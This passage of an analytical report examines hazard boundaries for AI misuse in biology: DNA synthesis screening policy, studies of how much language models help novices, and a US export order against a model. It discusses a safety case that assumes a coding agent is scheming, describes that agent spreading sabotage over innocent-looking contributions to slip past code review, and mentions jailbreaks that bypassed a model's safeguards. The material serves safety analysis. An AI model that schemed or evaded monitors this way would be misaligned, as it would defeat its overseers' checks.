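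RobotCorp assures its *configured instance*, which consists of a particular version of the model, the company's own software around it and a set of permissions. The system also includes the checks on the agent's code and the safety features of the robots. The base model, as Google supplies it, is part of the environment. If any part of the configuration changes, the agent may only propose code until RobotCorp has tested it again. Lee and colleagues raised the problem that a supplier's update can make a safety case out of date. This restriction deals with that problem, provided RobotCorp knows the model has changed.

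The safety case is meant to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means any death, more than one injury or a loss above $10 million. Barrett and colleagues divide this risk between people who misuse the agent, mistakes by the agent, and *scheming*, in which the agent secretly pursues a goal of its own:

1/20,000 (misuse) + 1/40,000 (mistakes) + 1/40,000 (scheming) = 1/10,000

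The researchers developed only the scheming part and left the other two to separate safety cases, so three quarters of the permitted risk, including all of the misuse risk, depends on arguments that the example does not contain. They also acknowledge that they did not derive the 1 in 10,000 target from anything.

Leaving the base model outside the boundary makes sense for scheming. RobotCorp can't change Google's weights, so it assumes the agent wants to do harm and relies on safeguards it does control. Hard physical limits on the robots work whatever the software does, and reviewers and automated tools check the agent's code before it enters the product. The one exception is that the draft also relies partly on Google's tests of whether the model is able to scheme. Barrett and colleagues found those tests weak and expect to remove that part.

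One of the proposed checks applies directly to the problem of help that builds up over time. An agent could spread a harmful change over several contributions that each look innocent, so RobotCorp would analyse the agent's whole history for behaviour that no single change reveals. A company has the same task when it searches an account's history for the prohibited project. Barrett and colleagues found no standard precedent for such a check in software, and they still need evidence that theirs works. Their safety case therefore supports only a decision to fund further development of the controls, and RobotCorp cannot yet use it to justify deployment.

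Misuse is harder for RobotCorp to deal with from inside its boundary. When the researchers compared their draft with British guidance on insider threats, they found that the draft left out an agent that teaches new skills to a malicious employee or helps an outsider get into the company's systems. They comment that in a real project such omissions might mean the company had chosen the wrong risks to focus on.

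The biological example shows why protections against scheming would not cover these cases. Sabotaged code has to pass RobotCorp's checks before it reaches a robot, but an employee can read biological advice as soon as the agent displays it and leave with it. The agent's permissions limit which files it can change but don't remove the model's knowledge of biology. RobotCorp could log conversations, restrict the agent to programming questions and look for employees who try to get round the restriction. But the scheming analysis alone would give the company no reason to do this, because biological advice from a coding agent doesn't damage the robots.

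## The hazard at the boundary of the wider society

If an employee reads biological advice on RobotCorp's coding agent and walks out with it, neither RobotCorp nor its model supplier can do anything more about it, but other people still can. The employee needs materials, which somebody has to sell, and a colleague or the police may notice what is going on. The societal boundary puts all these people inside the system, along with every AI provider, and the hazard becomes:

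*An unauthorised person or group holds both the know-how and the materials for the prohibited project, and nobody who could stop them is in a position to do so.*

"Unauthorised" again covers purpose as well as identity, so the statement allows for vaccine laboratories. "In a position to do so" covers information as well as power. A police force with every legal power it needs still can't act on a suspicious order that nobody has reported.

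The statement describes the situation just before any deaths. Someone in this position may still fail or give up, and if they do release an agent, a health service may contain the outbreak. Thomas's response requirement covers the stage after release.

### The narrower hazards as causes

The hazard doesn't mention an AI reply, or AI at all. People can learn from lectures, papers and colleagues as well as from chatbots, and the source makes no difference to a supplier or a doctor. Let k stand for "they have the know-how", m for "they have the materials" and u for "nobody is in a position to stop them". The societal hazard is then

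k ∧ m ∧ u

Suppose two companies run AI applications and a third developer has published its weights. With ∨ meaning "or", and o meaning that the person learned everything without AI,

k = (c₁ ∧ s₁ ∧ a₁) ∨ (c₂ ∧ s₂ ∧ a₂) ∨ (p ∧ c₃) ∨ o

Each bracketed term is a hazard from a narrower list. The first two are the two companies' application hazards, each of which contains a safeguarded-model hazard (c and s). The third is the open model's weights hazard. Any one of the three is enough to supply the know-how, but the societal hazard also requires m and u.

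If the first company improves its safeguards, it removes the hazard from its own list, but k remains "yes" while another route is open. The conditions m and u are outside the brackets, so every route depends on them. This is a strong argument for controlling materials, and AI developers have reason to support such controls because they cannot impose these themselves. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) introduces an open letter that calls for a legal duty to screen orders of synthetic DNA. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, as did leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA.

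The formula treats each route as all or nothing, but a person can combine partial help from several routes. Suppose a step requires 20 pieces of knowledge, and somebody gets eight from one assistant, seven from another and five from a textbook. Each AI company can find at most eight of the 20 in its own records and may conclude that the user is far from completing the step. Under the worst-case rule, each company should assume that the user can get the rest elsewhere, but it has no way to check.

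The loss in the worked example covers only deaths caused by someone who had AI help. The societal hazard also includes people who learned everything without AI. Suppliers and health agencies use the same measures against both groups, so they have little reason to keep two hazard lists. Only an analyst who wants to know how much AI adds needs to separate the groups, as in the uplift model.

### Who can change what

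| Party | States it can change | Condition affected |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers and application owners | Whether their products supply the know-how | k |
| DNA-synthesis companies and other suppliers | Which orders they fill, for whom, and what they report | m and u |
| Research funders and regulators | Which suppliers laboratories may use and which experiments may go ahead | k, m and u |
| Police | Whether anyone investigates a suspicious order or person | u |
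| Health agencies | How soon doctors detect an outbreak, and how ready vaccines and hospitals are | Response after a release |

Regulators have some influence over know-how because they can stop certain research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports on a July 2026 US policy. Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, wrote that one of its principles is that some categories of research are too risky to pursue. Governments can also influence when AI companies release their models.

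*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on American biosecurity, treats attribution, or working out who was behind an attack, as a form of deterrence. Someone who expects the police to identify them may never attempt an attack. The five-condition chain leaves this control out because it takes the person's intent as given. At the societal boundary, measures such as attribution can influence intent, although no party controls it completely.

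Health agencies matter most when prevention has failed, and they help whether an outbreak is deliberate or natural. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) describes the US biosecurity system as "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats". If that is right, a societal hazard list written on the assumption that health agencies will contain an outbreak understates the danger of some kinds of attack.

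### The law on screening DNA orders

Biologists can send a company a DNA sequence as a computer file and receive the DNA by post. Many companies screen these orders by looking for sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins and checking who the customer is. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. In the mid-2000s, private organisations developed screening software that synthesis companies could use voluntarily.

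A US government framework of April 2024 required laboratories with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that followed it, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness. An executive order of May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the framework.

The replacement arrived on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The main change is outside verification. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research organisations, explains that the earlier system relied mostly on suppliers' own statements that they complied. The National Institute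 of Standards and Technology (NIST) will now set standards and verify the screeners, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers.

An approved supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) to a verified screener. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders to federal authorities and keep records for at least eight years. Refusing an order acts on m, while reporting it acts on u, because the FBI can investigate only if someone alerts it. The records can help with attribution years later.

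The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

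These requirements will take full effect in October 2027, but only for recipients of federal life-science funding. NTI points out that the policy does not cover private laboratories, companies and individuals. Suppliers that serve both groups may choose to screen everybody, but those with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. A determined person needs only one careless supplier, so m depends more on the least careful supplier than on the average one. NTI wants Congress to extend the duty to every supplier by combining two bills that have bipartisan support.

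Biosecurity experts have welcomed the policy with reservations, as 王 reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* article. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said that the rules for machines apply only to new ones. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use, but doesn't require it. She considers screening necessary but only one of many tools, and wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness.

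The policy has no direct force abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt American rules without a treaty, and Hopkins thinks this economic incentive could spread screening. The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to ARI (2026), a campaign group.

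### Tests of screening

Screening software has to recognise dangerous sequences even when they are new, and AI can now help people design proteins that do not occur in nature. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four tools that their makers had recently updated to cope with AI-designed sequences. Two, as they stood, reliably detected dangerous fragments as short as 50 nucleotides, which exceeded what the 2024 framework asked for. The other two improved when upgraded. Horvitz still considers it urgent to develop other approaches, because the design tools keep improving.

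Screening software can do well in tests even if suppliers use it badly. A company might run an old version, or ignore a warning because the customer is in a hurry. NIST therefore intends to send test orders to suppliers as well as testing the software. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out industry-wide targets from Sentinel Bio, a funder of biosecurity work. The first is for more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. The second is for 90% of providers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. Even if the industry met both targets, some companies would be outside the screening system, so m could still be "yes".

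### Novices answering questions at a computer

Controls on materials matter more if AI is making the know-how common than if hardly anybody can acquire it. Two studies published in February 2026 measured how much language models helped beginners, one by testing answers on a computer and the other by testing work in a laboratory.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology for the computer-based study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Participants worked on questions and programming tasks from eight sets related to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest task. In the control condition, they could search the internet but not use AI. In the other condition, they could also use several leading models and compare the models' answers.

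Ten participants had non-technical backgrounds, with degrees in subjects such as English and film. They worked through the six written sets over two months, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most completed a single long task.

Overall, the models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so this is not the same as being 4.16 times more accurate, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe it. If 5% of answers are right, the odds are 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of about 0.22, or an accuracy of 18%. This fits the researchers' statement that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three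 and a half times the starting level.

Participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. On a test of solving practical problems in virology, they averaged 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for participants without AI and 22.2% for experts without AI. The exception was a long virology task for which everybody received the key scientific paper. Participants without AI scored 58.2% and those with it 53.4%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The models seem to have helped less when participants did not have to find the main source themselves.

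AI-assisted novices outscored the experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. This result is less impressive because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. The results on all six written sets also depend on only ten novices. Some participants had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, which an ordinary beginner might lack.

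The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. The researchers suggest that participants sometimes trusted the models too little, since 83% of those with AI tried to check the answers and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

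Both scores are useful for a hazard analysis, but at different boundaries. The model's own score measures its output at the safeguarded-model boundary. The assisted novices' score is evidence at the application boundary, because it also reflects many hours of use and how the novices interpreted the replies. In a worst-case environment, the user copies the better answer, so a cautious developer should use the higher score.

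Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. That is a poor result for the safeguards, but weaker evidence than a direct test, because a participant who never mentions a refusal may have asked only questions that the model was supposed to answer.

### Novices working in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this help carries over to physical work. They ran a randomised controlled trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. One group of 76 could use the internet without AI, and the other 77 could use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the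 random assignment.

From June to August 2025, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

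| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

The main result shows no benefit from AI, but with only nine successes, it is compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The work was much harder than they expected, and at the observed rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

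The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

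Participants with AI also got further before failing. They had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps, and those who grew cells tended to do so sooner. But the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

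This trial is evidence about k at the societal boundary, because know-how there includes being able to do the work as well as describe it. The researchers in effect set most of the other conditions to "yes". They used models without safety classifiers, supplied the laboratory and materials, and had no reason to stop anyone. The trial therefore did not test how well classifiers, suppliers or police would have worked. Someone acting alone would have to find a laboratory and connect the tasks into one project, though they could take longer than eight weeks and study at home.

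### The gap between the two results

The two findings are compatible because a model can make a beginner much better at answering questions without making them much better at keeping cells alive. The ratios are on different scales, so it's fairer to compare a roughly 3.5-fold rise in accuracy with a 1.42-fold rise in success at laboratory tasks. A developer who used question scores to estimate how many more people could carry out the prohibited project would probably have overestimated the effect of the models of that time.

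Participants in both studies used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, which are now more than a year old. The laboratory participants got newer models only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Anthropic's assessment of the model behind Fable 5.1 suggests that newer models can give a novice more help. Novices may also have become better at using AI. Neither study tested people with real biological training, who could make more use of a partly wrong answer.

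Bengio and colleagues, in the February 2026 edition of their report, describe several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices. This was a sensible response to uncertain evidence, since an interval that includes both no effect and a doubling does not justify removing a safeguard.

### A contrast from computer security

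In computer security, know-how is much closer to being enough on its own, because an attacker doesn't need to order materials or learn to handle cells. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found them during audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). The societal hazard in this case was:

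*Attackers know how to exploit a flaw that many websites still have, and the operators of those sites have not shielded them.*

Without an equivalent of m, defenders had to rely on three other controlled states. The people who knew about the flaws could decide when to disclose them. PHP's maintainers and the websites' operators determined how quickly fixes were written and installed. Operators could also limit access to their sites until the sites were safe. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how word leaked early, which weakened control over disclosure, and how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others then temporarily limited access.

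By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026). This shows that defenders still had useful options after the dangerous knowledge had started to spread, although it doesn't show which control limited the attacks or whether attackers would have moved quickly without the controls.

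The right place to intervene therefore depends on the harm. A software fix removes the flaw from every site that installs it, and operators can install it within hours. A vaccine protects people in a similar way but takes far longer to develop, make and distribute, so biological defence relies more on keeping materials from people who would misuse them. Removing hacking skill from AI models can also hinder defenders, who used that skill to find the flaws in the PHP case.

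### Whether general-purpose AI can be safe

When so much depends on suppliers, police and hospitals, a developer's claim that its model is safe needs explaining. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron because, following Leveson, he treats safety as a property of whole systems. On this view, designers should start from what a particular use requires and work down to requirements for each component. A general-purpose model has no particular use, so designers have no such requirements to start from.

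Dobbe also separates safety from reliability, which is how consistently a component does what its designers intended. Reliability is not sufficient for safety, because an accurate facial recognition system can help a malicious government persecute people. It isn't necessary either, since pilots can fly safely with imperfect weather forecasts by responding to changes. By the same reasoning, a biology model that always answers correctly could be more dangerous than one that makes mistakes, and a society with good controls on materials could tolerate an imperfect classifier.

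He advises that people who build safety-critical systems should often use simpler, specialised models. That may be good advice for a hospital choosing software to dose insulin, but it does little to stop the prohibited project, since the attacker can use a general assistant whatever the hospital buys. The oxymoron also depends on taking "safe" to mean safe for every use. A developer can claim without contradiction, though perhaps falsely, that a general-purpose product will not raise the risk of one kind of attack above a stated level in a stated environment.

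Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, an essay from November, argues that what AI developers call safety is really security. The argument compares the two in three respects:

| | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | The risk that society will tolerate | A policy written by the system's owner |
| Scope | The whole system, including its users | The edge that the policy draws, often around one component |
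| End point | Remaining risk that society accepts | None against an adversary who adapts, only criteria that the owner chooses |

Singhal illustrates the difference between security and safety with a gun in a locked box. The gun is secure because nobody unauthorised can use it, but a society is safe when people do not shoot each other, which depends on laws, training and norms. Developers' safety frameworks resemble the box. Each developer chooses which risks to track, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. The "conscience fallacy" is the belief that a system is safe because its most visible component has learned to refuse bad requests. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Singhal points out that the model lacks information about how people will use its answer.

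Singhal considers the objection that these frameworks already assess deployment risks and assign responsibility within the company. Singhal thinks it is reasonable to start from the model and necessary to put safeguards on it, but wrong to stop there and let the company decide which risks everyone else should tolerate. The argument is about what the measures should be called and who should judge them. Singhal leaves open how well they work, so the essay gives no reason to think that a classifier blocks fewer dangerous requests than its developer reports.

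Leveson's approach to hazards answers part of both criticisms. Designers can be responsible only for what they control, so a developer's hazard list should stop near the edge of its product. Anthropic, for example, can't decide which DNA orders a supplier fills. A list limited in this way is misleading only if somebody presents it as a list for the whole of society, which is also what Dobbe and Singhal object to. Singhal's proposal that people should answer for failures according to their knowledge, authority and ability to intervene is close to Leveson's principle.

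Her principle doesn't settle who should decide how much risk is tolerable. The stakeholders should decide, and here they include everybody who might catch the disease. A developer that sets its own threshold for pandemic risk makes that decision for them. Singhal's criticism is strongest on this point, and it would hold even if every safeguard worked perfectly.

The principle also doesn't excuse a developer from responsibility for everything outside its current control, because developers partly choose how much control to keep. A company that publishes a model's weights can't later stop a stranger from misusing a copy, but it chose to publish them and could foresee that the remaining protection would have to come from suppliers, police and health agencies.

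## How requirements and assumptions pass between the parties

Most parties in the worked example can change something at more than one boundary. The table lists what each can change. A *hosting company*, such as a cloud provider or a website that offers models for download, stores or runs other companies' models.

| Party | Weights | Safeguarded model | Application | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
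| Model developer | Training data, release, security against theft | Refusal training and classifiers | Usage rules, suspension of accounts | Warnings to other companies and the police |
| Hosting company | Security of its servers, which models it offers for download | Filters on the models it runs | Terms of service, which customers it accepts | Reports of misuse |
| Application maker | Which model it buys or downloads | Extra filters | Instructions, tools, data sources, who may sign up | Reports of misuse |
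| User | Nothing, unless they hold a copy | Wording of requests, reports of flaws | Purpose, who shares the login | Reports of other people's misuse |
| Supplier of materials | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Which orders it fills and reports |
| Government | Rules on releasing or exporting weights | Tests and corrections it can demand | Who may have access | Screening laws, policing, hospitals |

Many of these entries come from NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), guidance on the deliberate misuse of powerful general-purpose models. NIST describes the roles of eight groups, from cloud providers to the public. The list omits suppliers of laboratory materials because it follows the AI supply chain, but NIST accepts that controls on physical materials may affect the real risk substantially more than the model does.

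The user can change very little while someone else runs the model, but a user with a copy of the weights takes over most of the items in the three rows above.

### Ability, authority and knowledge

The table shows what each party is *able* to change. A party may also need legal authority to act and knowledge that something is wrong, and it can have one of the three without the others.

A dispute in June 2026 shows several such gaps. Researchers at Amazon knew how to bypass the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, but only Anthropic could retrain the classifiers. Anthropic could close any customer's account, but when the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals, it could not reliably identify them. The government could make the company comply within hours, though legal scholars doubted that export law gave it the authority to issue the order.

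A party that lacks authority, knowledge or control needs a different remedy for each. A legislature can grant authority, and another party can report what it knows, but neither can restore a developer's control over weights it has published.

### Requirements inward, assumptions outward

When one system sits inside another, the people responsible for each depend on the other's work. Those responsible for the outer system know what it has to avoid, so they pass requirements inward. A train company, for example, tells the maker of its doors that they must stay shut between stations. The people who build the inner system know how it behaves and what conditions they tested it under, so they pass assumptions outward. The door maker promises that the doors will stay shut, provided the train sends a reliable signal that it is moving.

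The same exchange happens with an AI model. Suppose the company behind a general assistant wants to stop any account from gathering enough help for a step of the prohibited project. It therefore requires the model's developer to block nearly all replies that would materially advance the project. The developer reports that its safeguards block 98% of these replies, assuming the classifiers check every message and nobody has connected the model to a database of dangerous material.

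If A stands for the developer's assumptions and G for its guarantee, the promise has the form

A ⇒ G

which means "if A holds, then G holds". The developer has to show that the whole statement is true, and the application maker has to show that A is true of its own product. If the application maker connects such a database after all, the developer hasn't broken its promise, but the 98% no longer tells anybody how safe the product is.

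Problems arise when a requirement doesn't reach anyone who can meet it, or an assumption doesn't reach anyone who will check it. For example, a requirement to close suspicious accounts is useless for a model that people run at home. Similarly, an administrator who switches off a safeguard may never see an assumption stated deep in a long technical document.

### The safety element out of context

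Car makers buy many parts from suppliers who don't yet know which vehicle a part will go into. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, allows for this with the *safety element out of context*, a part that the supplier analyses using stated assumptions about the vehicle. The car maker later checks those assumptions against the actual design.

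*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) uses a flat electric motor for an electric vehicle to show why a component supplier's analysis can be difficult. One of the three advised on the motor. A car could have one of these motors at each wheel, or one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel. It could also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one for each rear wheel. The effects of a fault depend on the arrangement. If a motor that drives one wheel suddenly stops, the car may pull to one side, whereas the loss of an axle motor affects both wheels. The supplier has to analyse every arrangement, which is more work than analysing one real car.

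McDermid and colleagues compare this kind of analysis to the tests AI developers run on new models, since both examine a component apart from its use. But the motor had only four arrangements, while a general-purpose model has uses its developer never thought of.

They call work on a model's general capabilities, and on the controls its developer can add, *upstream* safety. *Downstream* safety concerns a product in the place where people use it. Roughly, upstream work covers the weights and safeguarded-model boundaries, and downstream work begins at the application. They use a humanoid robot to show why the place matters. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's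 autonomy before they start work.

The two traditions also work with very different failure rates. Downstream engineers may aim for one dangerous failure in a million hours or operations, while upstream tests have found that tens of percent of jailbreak attempts succeed. McDermid and colleagues point out that nobody can judge whether such a rate is acceptable, however high it looks, without the context of use, which developers' safety frameworks largely leave out. Here the context includes the suppliers, police and hospitals that could keep a successful jailbreak from leading to deaths.

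Upstream and downstream lists also contain different kinds of entry. Google DeepMind tracks "critical capability levels", such as the ability to help non-experts develop known biological threats. McDermid and colleagues compare these to what aircraft engineers call *particular risks*, rather than classing them as hazards or failure modes. Particular risks are single failures with far-reaching effects, such as an engine that bursts and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. An application maker can't copy such an entry onto its own hazard list, because the entry doesn't specify which state of its product to prevent.

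One proposal for connecting the two lists is based on a method from the chemical industry, where analysts use guide words to think of ways a process could go wrong. Examples are "omission" (something does not arrive when it should) and "commission" (something arrives when it shouldn't). A model's developer could publish similar general classes of deviation, and each application maker would work out what they mean for its product. For "commission", the chemistry tutor's maker would ask what happens if the tutor answers a question far beyond the syllabus. McDermid and colleagues call the idea speculative, and somebody would have to test whether the classes are specific enough to be useful.

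### Legal roles

The EU's AI Act separates a general-purpose AI *model* from an AI *system*, which adds components such as a user interface. Under the Act, a *provider* develops a model or system and markets it under their own name, while a *deployer* uses a system professionally. For the chemistry tutor, the company that trained the underlying model is the model provider, the tutor's maker is the system provider and the school is a deployer. Someone who uses an assistant privately is not a deployer, so other laws have to cover anyone who attempts the prohibited project at home.

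European law now requires one part of the outward flow, from providers of general-purpose models to the companies that build on them. AI Tech Connect's *What activates on 2 August 2026* notes that the providers' duties include giving these companies information, and the law firm Cooley dates the duties to 2 August 2025.

Enforcement began a year later. The European Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and require corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm. Documents and access matter because a regulator can't use its authority over a model well if it knows nothing about the model.

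According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. This delay has little effect on the worked example. The Act's high-risk categories cover uses such as recruitment and medical devices, and a general assistant does not become high-risk merely because somebody could misuse it for biology. The Act deals with that danger mainly through its duties for the most capable models.

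The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which dates from July 2025, gives model providers a voluntary way to show that they meet those duties. The Commission still listed it among its guidance when enforcement began. Its safety and security chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", and the risks that providers must assess include chemical and biological weapons. A company that builds an application on someone else's model would normally have no reason to sign the Code, so the Code affects its product mainly through what the model provider does.

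The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus gives the AI Office sole oversight of a system when the same company or corporate group makes both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. One regulator can then examine the capability, safeguards and accounts together. But if the tutor's maker buys its model from another company, the AI Office supervises the model and, in most cases, a national authority supervises the tutor. The developer's assumptions then have to pass between two regulators as well as two companies.

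NIST's guidance is voluntary and has less official weight. Its web page, *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), still lists the document as a second draft, open for comments until 15 March 2025. President Trump revoked one of the executive orders behind the guidance five days after the draft's release. The guidance still divides the work sensibly. NIST mainly addresses the original developers, who know most about how they built a model, and advises application makers to start from what those developers tell them.

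In Britain, the Maritime and Coastguard Agency would be responsible for AI that plans ships' voyages, but McDermid and colleagues observe that sector regulators like this one have neither the legal powers nor the capacity to deal with risks outside their own field. They propose that national AI regulators study the dangers of general-purpose models across all sectors and advise the sector regulators, which would report wider concerns back. Without such an arrangement, a shipping regulator that found signs of biological misuse might have nobody to report them to.

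### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not tell which users the order covered, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

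He distinguishes three things that such an order might control, and they correspond to three of the boundaries:

- **The weights.** They are the clearest fit for export law, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would not have affected ordinary customers. It would have affected foreign staff, possibly including people needed to fix the problem.
- **Dangerous outputs.** Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which arguably includes some of a model's replies.
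- **Any access to the running model.** This is the application boundary, and Anthropic's account of the order puts it here. It also has the weakest legal basis, because US export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review also calls the law a strained fit and notes that the government had rescinded the rule that would have listed model weights as a controlled item.

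The order was badly designed as a requirement passed inward. The flaw was in the safeguards, but the order specified who could use the models. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details about the security concern. Thomas's method would have started with the state to prevent, such as the model producing code that exploits a software flaw, and left the company to decide how to prevent it. Anthropic eventually did roughly this by training a new classifier.

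The two sides also disagreed about how serious the flaw was, and they had no agreed scale for settling the argument. David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said the technique could help make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many less capable models could find the same software flaws, and that every model the company tested could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit.

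Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others are now drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. The scale would help a government give a company a requirement it can act on. But the score for added capability measures marginal risk, so it could fall because a competitor had released something dangerous.

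The Commerce Department lifted the order in stages. Its secretary, Howard Lutnick, first allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press. By then the department was deciding who could have an account, which the company normally decides. The controls ended on 30 June.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees the episode as part of an emerging system of licensing for the most powerful American models, although the government describes its review framework as voluntary. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) wrote in October that the administration had still not published the framework and that it was unclear which models it covered. Application makers can't plan for the framework's requirements without being able to read them.

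If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on the internet on 9 June, it could not have withdrawn them three days later. The department would also have had a legal problem, because the US export regulations generally don't cover unclassified technology or software that anyone can get freely on the internet (eCFR, *§ 734.7 Published*).

One of the regulation's exceptions covers files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The government could perhaps write a similar exception for AI models. That would give it authority over people who post the weights, but not the ability to recall the copies.

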